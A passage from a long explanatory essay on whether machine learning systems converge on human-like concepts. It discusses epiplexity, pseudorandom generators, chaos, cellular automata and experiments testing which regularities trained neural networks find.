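Today's AI systems are a poor test of how much these differences lead predictors to different regularities, because they learn mostly from what people have recorded. Ordinary cameras capture the light that human eyes can see, and most microphones cover the range of human hearing. People then choose what to photograph, write about and keep. If a network trained on photographs and another trained on text both form a concept of cars, the reason may be that people photograph cars and write about them. Networks also tend to have similar designs and a similar bias towards simple solutions. Sceptics about convergence argue that these facts explain the agreement between networks without supposing that every capable predictor would form a concept of cars.

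Wolfram says that a neural network with random weights performs a computation fundamentally as sophisticated as a trained network's, but people can't make sense of it. In his view, trained networks seem familiar because developers have set them up to align with human ways of thinking.

A defender of convergence can reply that it should appear only when a general-purpose system learns from many kinds of data together, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. Sceptics have two answers. First, people designed all the instruments and chose what to measure, so a larger collection of data still shows the world as people measure it. Second, physics itself may be a patchwork of theories. Ray optics, for example, predicts infinitely bright light where rays focus, while wave optics predicts a finite brightness with fine fringes around it. A system that had learned only ray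 optics couldn't work out the fringes by extending what it knew. Data from many scales might therefore lead to many separate descriptions instead of a single shared one.

Neither answer is conclusive. Instruments that people design can still record things nobody expected. Wolfram recounts that in the early days of radio, Marconi picked up eerie sounds in the middle of the Atlantic, and Tesla had a theory that such signals came from Martians. They actually came from the Earth's ionosphere. Humans and machines could also share a patchwork of theories. Physicists know both ray optics and wave optics, and they know when to use each, so having the same two theories would not make a machine hard to understand.

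The sceptics are right, however, that agreement between networks trained on similar human data can't show what other predictors would do. A better test would compare networks whose data have little in common, such as one trained on photographs and one trained only on simulations of quantum systems or folding proteins. If they represented the same things where their subjects overlapped, shared human data would be a much less plausible explanation for the agreement. The section on trained neural networks covers the existing experiments.

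The reason for the agreement may not matter in practice at first. Soto suggested that developers could, if necessary, train an AI on the kinds of large-scale tasks they want it to handle. Its concepts might then stay close to ours. But the agreement would result from how developers train their systems, and it could disappear if the training changed.

### Which differences lead to refinements

A machine that differs from people in one of these ways may end up with a sharper version of a human concept, a blunter version, or a concept that is neither. Under the earlier definition of refinement, the examples are classified as follows.

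| What differs | The two descriptions | How they are related |
|---|---|---|
| Time scale | Arrival of each photon; brightness | The photons refine the brightness |
| Tolerance of error | Brown's first pattern; Jones's first pattern | Brown's refines Jones's |
| Way of feeding | Each insect; amount of insects in an area | Each insect refines the amount |
| Goal | Pressure, volume and temperature; volume alone | The full summary refines the volume |
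| Means of control | Thrust of each rotor; lift, tilt and turn | Identical |
| Senses | Colour; scent | Neither refines the other |
| Choice of pattern | Odd or even dots; every third dot | Neither refines the other |

Predictors that differ in time scale or tolerance of error mostly settle on more or less detailed descriptions of the same quantity. For example, a brain fast enough to register individual photons could work out brightness just by counting them.

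The thrusts of a quadcopter's four rotors determine its total lift, its tilt in two directions and its turn. Lift is the sum of the thrusts, each tilt depends on the difference between opposite sides, and turn depends on the difference between the rotors that spin one way and those that spin the other. The four thrusts can also be worked out from lift, turn and the two tilts, so the two descriptions are equivalent. Yet people can fly only by thinking in terms of lift, tilt and turn, which shows that equivalent descriptions may not be equally usable.

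Different senses are the clearest source of descriptions that don't determine each other. Two white rabbits can smell different, and a white rabbit and a brown one can smell much the same. But an animal's presence affects both how a place looks and how it smells, so a dog and a person can both infer that there is a rabbit in the hedge, just as two observations can share a natural latent. They are more likely to agree on the rabbit than on its colour or scent, and they can't expect to share a regularity that only one of their senses picks up.

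History can lead to any of these relations. A specialist's vocabulary often just divides familiar things more finely, but the concepts of a field of mathematics built on unfamiliar axioms may neither combine to form ours nor be formed by combining ours. Built-in assumptions differ from history because they can lead to contradictory predictions. The learners who predicted 31 and 32 can't both be right about the same source.

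When neither description refines the other, keeping both gives a third description that refines each of them. The player who knew both patterns in the betting game had this combined description. People could learn such a machine concept in addition to their own. Whether a predictor can keep both depends partly on its computing power, which the next section discusses.

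## What more computing power reveals

Whether a predictor can find a regularity, or keep several at once, depends partly on how much computing power it has. More power can expose order in data that looked random. It can also allow finer or more numerous abstractions, or make an abstraction unnecessary because the predictor can simulate the system directly. People can roughly follow a machine whose abstractions merely refine theirs, but if it has found hidden order, they may have no rough version of that order to start from. A machine that simulates the system directly may not be using concepts at all.

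### Structure and randomness on a budget

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that help distinguish these effects. They build on a two-part description of data, made up of a program that captures the regularities and a list of whatever the program fails to predict. The shorter description of Dennett's noisy black bars, a simple rule plus corrections, had this form.

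Finzi and colleagues add a time limit. Let X be a random source of strings of n binary digits. A program P qualifies if it can calculate the probability of any string, and can also generate strings with those probabilities, in at most T steps. Among the qualifying programs, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in binary digits. The second is the average number of further digits needed to specify a string, given the program. If P gives a string a probability of 1/8, specifying it takes three further digits. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the source for that budget, and the average number of further digits needed with P* is its *time-bounded entropy*. Fair coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of n and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every string the same probability does as well as any other.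 A source that always alternates 0 and 1 has almost no epiplexity or time-bounded entropy.

A larger computing budget can't lengthen the best total description, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. But the description's two parts, the program and the list of corrections, can change in different ways. Finer abstractions make the program longer and the corrections shorter. Simulation can make the program shorter. Discovering hidden order can shorten the corrections enormously while the program stays about the same length.

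Epiplexity measures how much structure a predictor extracts. Two predictors with equal epiplexity could rely on entirely different regularities, so the measure can't establish convergence by itself. The formal definition limits only the time it takes to run the predictor's program, not the effort of finding it. But when Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity in practice, they train neural networks and count the training towards the budget. In the simpler of their two methods, they add up how far a network's error at each stage of training exceeds its final error. The total is zero for a network that never improves, low for one that masters the task almost at once, and high for one that keeps improving for a long time.

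### Finer and more numerous abstractions

Finzi and colleagues tested these measures on three elementary rules. They used transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, with one to nine layers. Each network received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers first ran every starting row for 1,000 steps to remove short-lived patterns.

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's previous colour, so after 48 steps the row has moved 48 places to the right with its original colours. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30 they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was negligible. Under rule 54, a white cell turns black if either neighbour is black, and a black cell stays black only if both neighbours are white. This produces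 localised structures that move and collide. The networks kept improving on rule 54 as their computing budget grew, and they extracted much more structure from it than from the other two rules.

Finzi and colleagues' experiment does not justify their description of rule 30's output as inherently intractable to predict with limited computation. Running rule 30 for 48 steps on 64 cells takes only 3,072 cell updates. By a standard estimate, the largest network performed more than 50 million arithmetic operations for each cell it predicted, but it had only nine layers in which to carry out 48 successive steps. The physicist Crutchfield (1994) argues in *The Calculi of Emergence* that what an observer regards as ordered or random depends on its data, memory and time, and even more on how it organises them. Two predictors with equal computing power may therefore find different regularities because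 one can perform more steps in sequence.

In chess, the extra structure is easier to relate to human concepts. Finzi and colleagues trained networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on recorded games. One version of the data listed the moves and then the final position, and the other put the final position first. Playing through the moves gives the final position, but working out the moves from the final position is much harder. With little computing power, epiplexity was about the same for both versions, but with more, it was higher when the final position came first.

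The researchers suggest that small networks learn only surface statistics that both versions share, while larger ones need to represent the board better to handle the harder version. After further training on new tasks, networks that had been given the position first were more accurate than the others at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The two groups did about equally well on chess puzzles. The additional structure was useful for at least one task that the original training didn't include.

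Larger computing budgets seem to reveal structure in ordinary text gradually. Finzi and colleagues combined their definitions with published measurements of how language models' errors fall as the models and their training data grow. When computing power is scarce relative to the data, epiplexity, their measure of structure, grows roughly as T^0.19, where T is the computing budget. A hundred times the budget extracts about 2.4 times as much structure and removes just over a quarter of the unpredictability that a perfect model of this kind could avoid.

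Wolfram expects bigger brains to gain abstractions in a similar way. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and he suggests a bigger brain might handle millions. Single words would then replace many phrases, so its sentences would need less nesting. Its thinking would differ fairly mildly from human thought if each new word stood for a phrase people could spell out. But Wolfram also thinks a larger brain could reach further into a network of abstractions, and some of what it found there might not be a combination of human concepts.

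### Order that stays hidden

Some order might not come into view gradually at all. A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast procedure G that stretches a random seed of k digits into a longer string that no fast test can reliably distinguish from coin flips. More exactly, let D be any test that answers 1 or 0 and whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. As k grows, the difference

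|Pr[D(G(seed)) = 1] − Pr[D(coin flips) = 1]|

must eventually become smaller than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every further power. An equivalent condition is that no fast predictor who has seen the beginning of the string can guess the next digit noticeably better than chance. The programming library Jax, for example, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

A cryptographically secure generator can turn a seed of 128 binary digits into a string of a million. The generator and the seed describe the string completely, but to a fast predictor without the seed, the string is almost a million digits of noise. Finzi and colleagues prove this as follows. Suppose a fast program P saves at least ten digits on some strings, meaning that it gives each of them at least 1,024 times the probability that coin flipping would. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so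 P can favour at most one string in 1,024 this strongly. Coin flips therefore produce a favoured string with probability at most 1 in 1,024. If the generator produced favoured strings noticeably more often, running P would be a fast way to tell its output from coin flips, which the definition of a secure generator rules out.

The same reasoning applies to savings of one digit, two digits and so on. Adding up these cases shows that P saves at most about two of the million digits on average. The epiplexity is also negligible, because a fast program can extract hardly any structure from the string.

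A predictor with time to try every seed can discard those whose output disagrees with the digits it has seen. Each new digit eliminates about half of the remaining wrong seeds. After 150 digits, the chance that any wrong seed survives is about one in four million. The predictor can then compute the other 999,850 digits without error.

A predictor with time to try only a thousandth of the seeds has one chance in a thousand of finding the right one. If it fails, it has ruled out those seeds but hasn't found even an approximate pattern, so it still can't predict the next digit. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds of 128 binary digits, so a machine that tried a trillion every second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

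Finzi and colleagues may have observed a small search of this kind. They ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from a neural network. The network had to predict the final row cell by cell, and could use the first cells of that row as clues to the hidden ones. It eventually reached the lowest possible error each time, but the training required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. That is what we would expect if the network had learned to try every possibility for the hidden cells, at most 32, and eliminate those that didn't fit. The networks also extracted more structure when cells were hidden, since they had to learn to work backwards from the final row, which the process that produced the data never did.

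Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The theorem also describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it doesn't give a threshold for any particular generator. Somebody might find a weakness that makes one generator easy to predict without trying every seed. But the essay *Irreducible Detail* argues that a general way of breaking all codes is unlikely to exist, because breaking them requires knowing many specific things about particular codes. If so, even a very capable predictor would find this kind of order in scattered places, and a discovery about one generator might help little in predicting the next.

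The starting state of a pseudorandom process can be as hard for a predictor with limited computing power to work out as a billiard player's exact aim after the balls have collided. But the generator's output contains enough information to recover that starting state, or seed, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation required. A machine that could do that computation would have a regularity that is neither a finer nor a coarser version of anything people had noticed. Its advantage would be in finding the seed, since anyone who learned the 128 digits could run the generator too.

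### When a growing model changes kind

The order behind much apparent randomness is easier to find than in this case. Crutchfield (2011) notes in *Between order and chaos* that many processes that look random are highly ordered and follow simple rules. His earlier work describes how an observer with limited resources might discover such order.

The observer treats two histories as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions, and each group of equivalent histories becomes one state of a model. If the model keeps needing more states as the data gets longer, the observer moves to a more powerful class of model and starts again, as the online notebook *Computational Mechanics* explains. According to the reading list *Computational Mechanics Lectures*, the first paper on this method was Crutchfield and Young's *Inferring Statistical Complexity* (1989), which applied it to chaotic maps.

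The onset of chaos provides an example that is easy to check. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with r × x × (1 − x). If r is 3.2, the values settle into a cycle of two. As r increases, the length of the cycle doubles to 4, 8, 16 and so on, after smaller and smaller increases, until at about r = 3.57 the values never settle into a cycle of any length. Start from x = 1/2 at exactly this point, and write 1 whenever a new value is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. The result begins

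```
1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1
```

An observer could model this by repeating its first eight digits, 10111010. The model is wrong only at a third of the positions that are multiples of eight, which is one error in 24 digits. Repeating the first 16 digits gives one error in 48, and repeating the first 1,024 gives one in 3,072. The errors never stop, because a machine with a fixed number of states must eventually repeat itself and this sequence doesn't.

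A short rule nevertheless gives every digit exactly. The digit at any position depends on how many times the position number can be halved before it becomes odd. If that count is odd, the digit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Position 1,048,576 takes 20 halvings, so its digit is 1. This rule is about as simple as the eight-digit cycle, but it requires a memory that can hold numbers of any size, which a machine with a fixed number of states doesn't have.

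Each longer cycle corrects some of the previous one's errors. An observer could keep lengthening the cycle indefinitely without noticing the halving rule, which belongs to a different class of model. Switching to that class makes the model short again.

According to Crutchfield, an observer's limited resources drive the discovery of new structures. An observer with room for only 16 states has a strong reason to look for another kind of model, whereas one with room for a million can tolerate one error in about three million digits. More memory can therefore delay the discovery of a simple exact rule. A machine might predict a process almost perfectly from an enormous table, while people, who can't store the table, have found the rule. Their concepts would then differ because people had less memory, and the human description would be more accurate.

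### Simulation in place of abstraction

The Game of Life shows how computing power can make an abstraction unnecessary. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. One pattern of five cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps by moving it 1,000 cells along the diagonal. A predictor with enough computing power can get the same answer by applying the rule 4,000 times, without having the concept of a glider.

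Finzi and colleagues use this game to explain why a predictor with less computing power may need a longer program. A predictor with unlimited computing power needs only the rule and instructions to repeat it. One that lacks the computing power to run the rule has to learn to recognise blocks, oscillators, gliders and other objects, and to predict how they move and what happens when they collide. The larger the board, the more kinds of object it helps to know.

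In a system that Finzi and colleagues call *epiplexity-emergent*, two predictors with different amounts of computing power need programs of about the same length to predict one step. To predict many steps, however, the weaker predictor needs a longer program, and the difference in length grows without limit as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, but their experiment with rule 54 shows a similar effect.

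The networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead, some directly and others by first writing out intermediate rows. At small budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, networks that wrote out 16 rows, each four steps after the last, did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the direct networks learned more of the moving structures and their collisions as the budget grew, and that the step-by-step networks had probably learned to simulate the rule.

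Networks that wrote out two, four or eight rows had no such advantage, probably because each jump was still too hard. After four steps of an elementary rule, a cell depends on nine starting cells, which can form 512 patterns. After eight steps it depends on 17 cells, which can form 131,072.

The explanation fits the results well, but it is an inference from the lengths of the descriptions. The researchers also trained the step-by-step networks on the correct intermediate rows. A predictor that saw only rows 64 steps apart would first have to work out the rule, so extra computing power alone might not make simulation possible.

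In chess, too, enough computing power could in principle replace concepts such as a weak pawn. Given enough time, a short program can play perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, stores what it has learned in tens of millions of parameters.

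However, the definition of epiplexity overstates how readily predictors would give up abstractions. It selects the shortest program that meets the time limit, regardless of how early that program finishes. A machine with enough computing power to simulate a glider for 4,000 steps may still do better to move it 1,000 places directly and use the saved computation for something else. Wolfram argues that brains need abstraction because they can't go through all the steps, whereas computers often can. That explains why people rely on abstractions, but it doesn't mean a machine will simulate whenever it can.

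Finzi and colleagues also regard the rule 54 result as unusual. They expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data, unless the amount of computation is extraordinarily high. A program that simulated the basic laws of physics might describe the world's texts and images more briefly than any neural network, but it would probably need more computation than any physical observer could perform. Direct simulation can therefore realistically replace abstraction mainly in small systems whose rules are known exactly.

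### What a hundred times the computing power buys

How far simulation can replace abstraction depends on how quickly the computation it requires grows with the number of steps. Running rule 30 from a single black cell for t steps takes about t² updates, so a hundred times the computing power allows only ten times the steps, such as ten million rows instead of one million. If the width of the row is fixed, it does allow a hundred times the steps. On a two-dimensional grid, a pattern can also spread up and down, so the number of updates grows as t³ and the same increase in computing power allows about 4.6 times the steps.

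Chaos limits prediction more severely. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. A starting error a thousand times smaller keeps the forecast useful for about 20 more days, because the error needs about ten more doublings to reach the same size (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A starting error a million times smaller adds only about 40 days. Reducing the error takes better measurements as well as more computation, and *Irreducible Detail* points out that thermodynamics makes precise information about a system's state very hard to obtain.

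Even with perfect measurements, a computer would have to represent the air on a grid. Suppose the starting error is proportional to the spacing of the grid points. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions, and halving the time step to match, takes 16 times the computation and adds two days to the forecast. A hundred times the computing power then adds about 3.3 days.

| Task | Cost grows as | What 100 times the computing power buys |
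|---|---|---|
| Following a one-row automaton for t steps | t² | 10 times the steps |
| Following the Game of Life for t steps | t³ | 4.6 times the steps |
| Trying every seed of k digits | 2ᵏ | Seeds with 6 or 7 more digits |
| Examining every line of play for d moves, with 30 choices per move | 30ᵈ | 1.4 more moves |
| Adding d days to the weather forecast above | 4ᵈ | 3.3 more days |

These modest returns make convergence more likely. A machine with a hundred or a thousand times more computing power than another could simulate only a little further ahead, and beyond that point it would need regularities too. A good shortcut can help much more. In rule 90, for example, a single XOR replaces about a million cell updates. A predictor may therefore gain more from finding a new regularity than from applying much more computing power to an old method.

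In a chaotic system, predictors with very different amounts of computing power may also reach the same statistical description. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos with three variables. They gave it the starting values to ten binary digits each and had it predict a state so much later that small errors would have grown about ten trillionfold. Its predictions were hardly better than those of a model that didn't receive the starting values. Yet both learned roughly how often the system visits each region of its butterfly-shaped pattern. A faster computer couldn't recover the missing detail from ten digits, so it would have to rely on much the same distribution.

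The amount of data also sets a limit, because under the formulas of Finzi and colleagues, the epiplexity of a fixed collection of text approaches a ceiling as computing power increases. With the figures they use for language, a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) contain at most about 11 gigabytes of extractable structure, alongside about 330 gigabytes that remain unpredictable. Doubling the amount of text raises the ceiling by about 64%. These figures rely on the simpler method of measuring epiplexity, which usually gives the higher estimate, and they assume that the smooth trends seen in existing models continue. They therefore can't exclude a sudden change like the one with rule 54, in which a larger computing budget gives access to a much shorter program.

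## Which regularities trained neural networks find

To find out whether networks and people use the same regularities, researchers have to identify which ones a trained network has found. They can't determine this from its epiplexity. A match is evidence for convergence only if the network could have found regularities people didn't already know and the researchers would have noticed them.

### Wolfram's tests

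In March 2024 Wolfram published several tests of whether neural networks can find pockets of reducibility. In one, he trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide. The network received the top half of each pattern and had to continue it. It basically succeeded when the behaviour was simple, but with complicated behaviour it was often vaguely right and wrong in the details, and small errors led to larger ones. More training helped, though the improvement seemed to be levelling off.

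People can also predict the simple parts of such a pattern, so the network found a regularity they already knew. The test could have revealed a difference between the network and people, because Wolfram would have noticed if the network had correctly continued a part that looks random to people. But one network's failure on one automaton is weak evidence that those parts contain no regularity, especially since the training examples were a tiny sample of the 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible starting rows.

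Wolfram also had a network arrange pictures of automata with different rules so that similar pictures lay close together. The map almost reproduced the four classes of behaviour he identified in 1983. He treats the remaining mismatch as a shortfall, but it could also mean that the network grouped some rules by a regularity he had never noticed. To tell which, someone would have to check whether the network's groups predict anything about the rules that his classes don't.

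Wolfram conjectures that if networks work much as brains do, they might find only the pockets that people could also find easily, for instance by looking at a suitable picture. But brains learn from the senses, whereas developers can train a network directly on chemical structures, financial transactions or interactions between organisms, so he also conjectures that such a network might find pockets nobody knows about. He thinks some way of displaying these pockets would quite likely make them obvious to people, but he sees plenty of ways this could fail. For example, a pattern might be visible only in a three-dimensional volume, and people find it hard even to tell the shapes of fluffy clouds apart.

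A simpler test shows how much a network's design affects its predictions. Wolfram trained small networks on part of a smooth wave, such as the motion of a weight on a spring. The networks reproduced that part but did not continue the wave correctly. When he varied the *activation function*, the formula that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs, the continuation changed, and its shape resembled that of the function. He concludes that there are no "model-less models", meaning that every network has some assumption about its data built in. The learners who continued 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 31 and 32 also relied on assumptions.

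### When a network fails to find a regularity

Wolfram also tested a network on the three-body problem, in which three masses move under each other's gravity. The network did decently on simple paths and worse on complicated ones. He takes this as further evidence that the problem is irreducible, but such failures are hard to interpret, as experiments with the Game of Life show.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, trained networks to predict the grid one or more steps ahead. They set the weights of a small network by hand to show that 25 adjustable weights are enough to predict one step perfectly. But when they trained 64 such networks from random starting weights, only about 4.7% found a solution. Networks three times as wide succeeded more than half the time. For two steps, none of the smallest networks succeeded, and for three or more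 steps even networks 24 times as wide were unreliable. Success also depended on the exact starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon reversed the sign of one weight in a starting set that had led to success, training failed about a fifth of the time.

Predicting one step of the Game of Life involves no irreducibility, since each cell's next state depends on only nine cells. The networks failed because the rule was hard to find, not because it was hard to use. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports that no minimal network learned to predict three or more steps, and suggests that the game's unpredictability is the likely reason. But Springer and Kenyon's hand-set solution covers any number of steps and needs only 71 weights for three, so a network of that size can make the prediction. Unpredictability might still make the weights harder to find.

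A different activation function removes most of the difficulty for one step. Let N be the number of neighbours that are on, and let C be 1 if the cell itself is on and 0 if it is off. Define

x = 2N + C

Under the rules of the game, the cell will be on at the next step exactly when x is 5, 6 or 7. The expression 2 − (x − 6)² is positive for those three values and negative for all the others, so a single parabola represents the whole rule. The usual activation function, ReLU, leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of a ReLU unit can rise or fall as x grows, but not both, so the network has to combine several units in the right way.

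Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, gave small networks an adjustable parabola as their activation function, and all 128 training runs learned the rule. None of their 16 runs with minimal ReLU networks did. A version of ReLU with an adjustable slope for negative inputs also succeeded in 124 of 128 runs. The data contained the same regularity throughout, and the form of the network largely determined whether training found it. The network may likewise be the reason for a failure on another automaton or on three orbiting masses, so repeated failures with similar networks are weaker evidence of irreducibility than they seem.

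*Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (2018) shows that networks that apply small filters at every place on the grid can represent any cellular automaton. However, a network that can represent a regularity won't necessarily learn it.

### Networks that agree on ordinary tests

Some recent experiments test whether networks can infer a rule they were not trained on. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) uses an eight-by-eight grid whose edges wrap around. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black, so there are 18 possible situations and 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible rules. The network is given eight successive grids produced by an unfamiliar rule and has to predict the next eight, a total of 512 cells.

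A standard convolutional network, which applies small repeated filters, got 96.3% of the cells right but only 18.9% of the sequences entirely right. If its errors had been independent, almost no sequence would have been perfect, so they must have been concentrated in some of the sequences. Wolfram's "vaguely right" continuations could similarly have come from a network that had learned much of the automaton's rule or from one that had learned only what its patterns usually look like.

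Guo and Liu found that the arrangement of information mattered more than network size. A small transformer completed 25.8% of the sequences, but 99.9% when they supplied each cell together with its neighbourhood in the previous grid. A network with 2,600 parameters, designed to store each situation next to what followed it, completed all of them, while a standard transformer with 6.6 million parameters completed 52.7%.

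Guo and Liu's hardest test, which bears most directly on convergence, used rules with a hidden symmetry. If a cell has three or four black neighbours, its next colour when it is black is always the opposite of its next colour when it is white. Guo and Liu removed some situations from the grids the network saw but kept the matching situations in which the cell had the opposite colour. A network that had learned the symmetry could look up the matching situation and reverse the answer. Two versions of one network, which differed in how many times they could consult stored observations, both scored 100% on the ordinary tests but scored 71.5% and 99.5% on this one. Two predictors can therefore agree perfectly on familiar cases and still rely on different regularities.

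*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) creates a similar gap in a single elementary rule. Under rule 150, a cell turns black if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood (itself and the cell on each side) are black. Suppose a network never receives feedback on what follows 111 (three black cells). The three most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all yield white, so a learner that goes by similarity will predict white for 111 too. In effect, it will have learned rule 22, which differs from rule 150 only in that entry. The only evidence for the correct answer, black, is indirect, because a wrong colour leads to wrong predictions in later rows.

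Gray trained small transformers to predict four steps at a time, withholding each of the eight entries in turn. After a short training, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing entry. With longer training on the entries that had failed, 47 of 60 runs recovered them. Networks of the same design, trained on the same kind of data, therefore learned different rules at first, and more training brought most of them to the same one. This gives some support for convergence, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the later rows allow only one correct answer. Gray also points out that different internal circuits can compute the same function, so networks that have all recovered rule 150 may still represent it differently.

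In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer beforehand. The same is true of *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), which tests two-layer transformers on elementary and other rules absent from their training and scores them cell by cell. These tests measure only how closely a network matches the known rule, so a network that found a good coarse description nobody had thought of would at best get a middling percentage of cells right.

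### Descriptions that programs choose

Researchers can instead have a program produce its own description and then examine the result. *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata* (Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov, 2021) does this for automata too large to inspect cell by cell. Its simplest method counts how often each small block of cells occurs, then colours common and rare blocks differently. It also uses an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress each block into a few numbers and reconstruct the block from them.

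Their best example is rule 18, which turns a cell black only after 001 or 100. The pattern it produces from a random start contains a regularity we can check by hand, though it looks disordered. Suppose every second cell is white in some stretch of the row. Each of those cells turns black exactly when its two neighbours differ, as it would under rule 90. The cells in between have white neighbours on both sides, so they all turn white, and every second cell is white again, one place further along. As long as this continues, rule 18 acts as rule 90, and rule 90's shortcut works. The shortcut fails where two such stretches meet, one with its white cells in even positions and the other with them in odd positions.

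James Hanson and Crutchfield located these boundaries in 1992 by a method that requires analyzing the rule mathematically. Cisneros and colleagues located very similar ones by counting pairs of cells, without using the rule. Two adjacent black cells can't occur inside such a stretch, so rare pairs are a clue to where it ends. In rule 54, too, their method picked out nearly the same moving structures as Hanson and Crutchfield's.

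Two very different methods found the same boundaries, which is better evidence for convergence than a network reproducing a known rule. However, the researchers also processed the programs' output. For rule 18 they merged two versions of the filtered picture, and for rule 54 they marked differences between neighbouring cells. In both cases the processed picture resembled the known result. They compared their pictures with earlier work on rules that people had already analysed, so they could easily have mistaken a structure missing from that work for noise.

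For two-dimensional automata, they used a score for how interesting a pattern is. They selected the 100 highest-scoring of 3,600 rules, shrank the patterns eightfold and checked how many were still interesting. The share was 19.3% with simple averaging, 82.4% with block counting and 84.2% with the autoencoder, so the network had almost no advantage over counting. The score correlated well with people's judgements in a user study. That makes it useful for visualisation, but it also means that structure people would overlook is less likely to score highly.

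The shrunken patterns also don't have to follow a rule of their own, so they needn't be coarse-grainings in the strict sense. The network in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to finding strict coarse-grainings. It compresses a system's state into a few variables, predicts their next values, and expands those values back into a full state, which has to resemble the real one. It also favours variables whose successive values strongly determine each other.

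The researchers tried this on a standard epidemic model, whose state consists of the proportions of healthy and infected people. They recorded each proportion twice with added noise, which gave the network four numbers. From these, the network learned two variables that changed over time in the same way as the epidemic model. It successfully learned to ignore the noise, but the researchers had made the data from two known variables and had set the network to find two. They also applied the method to brain scans of 830 people watching the same film, and it described brain activity with a single number. Here the network could have found something new, but there was no known correct answer to compare it with.

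### Variables chosen from video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, did not fix even the number of variables in advance. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. Each video frame consists of 49,152 numbers, and a network learned to compress frames into a much shorter list and predict the next frames from it. The researchers then estimated how many numbers on that list could vary independently, based on how quickly the count of neighbouring states grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a state takes in about four times as many neighbours if the system has two independent variables, and about 16 times as many if it has four.

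For a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, the estimate was four. This agrees with physics, which describes the system by two angles and two angular velocities. The agreement is informative because the network could have led to a different number. It is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, on the grounds that positions and velocities come in pairs. That assumption comes from human physics and doesn't fit every system. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) includes a counterexample, the flow behind a cylinder, which has three variables.

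A second network had to compress the double pendulum's state into four numbers. To interpret these numbers, Chen and colleagues trained a separate small network to translate them into the usual quantities. It recovered the two angles with errors of about 10 degrees and the two angular velocities with errors of about 88 and 127 degrees per second. The four numbers therefore contained much of the information that physicists use, but none of them had to be an angle or a velocity.

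A network's choice of unfamiliar variables isn't surprising. The sum and difference of a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, for example, describe its state as completely as the original pair, although neither has a name. But not every plausible replacement works. Kinetic and potential energy, which Chen and colleagues suggest as an alternative pair for a simple pendulum, are the same whether the arm is passing a given point on its way up or down, so predicting their next values also requires knowing the direction of motion.

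In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024) later tried to express Chen's variables as formulas. They searched combinations of angles, angular velocities, sines, sums, differences and products, and found none that captured the variables. They then trained a new network whose variables also had to follow simple dynamics and change smoothly over time, and the result was much easier to describe.

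| System | Measure | Chen and colleagues' method | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | Information shared with the usual variables | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Single pendulum | Error of the best formula | 0.34 | 0.006 |
| Double pendulum | Information shared with the usual variables | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Double pendulum | Error of the best formula | 0.26 | 0.007 |

For the double pendulum, both sets of variables share about the same amount of information with the angles and angular velocities, but the error of the best formula is nearly 40 times smaller for the new set. The sets therefore differ mainly in how hard they are to translate, not in how much they reveal about the pendulum. People may share a machine's information without being able to recognise it, as with the product of two primes. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* also supports the importance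 of smoothness, describing the states learned without smoothness constraints as "highly disorganized".

This result can support either side of the argument about convergence. Zhang and colleagues required smoothness and simple dynamics because the variables that people use tend to have these properties. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that a network would learn human variables without those requirements, and the network trained without them didn't. But these properties also make variables easier to predict from one frame to the next. Chen's second network only had to reconstruct its input, not predict anything with its four variables, so making them smooth wouldn't have helped it. A network that had to predict far ahead with little computation might have learned smooth variables without an explicit requirement.

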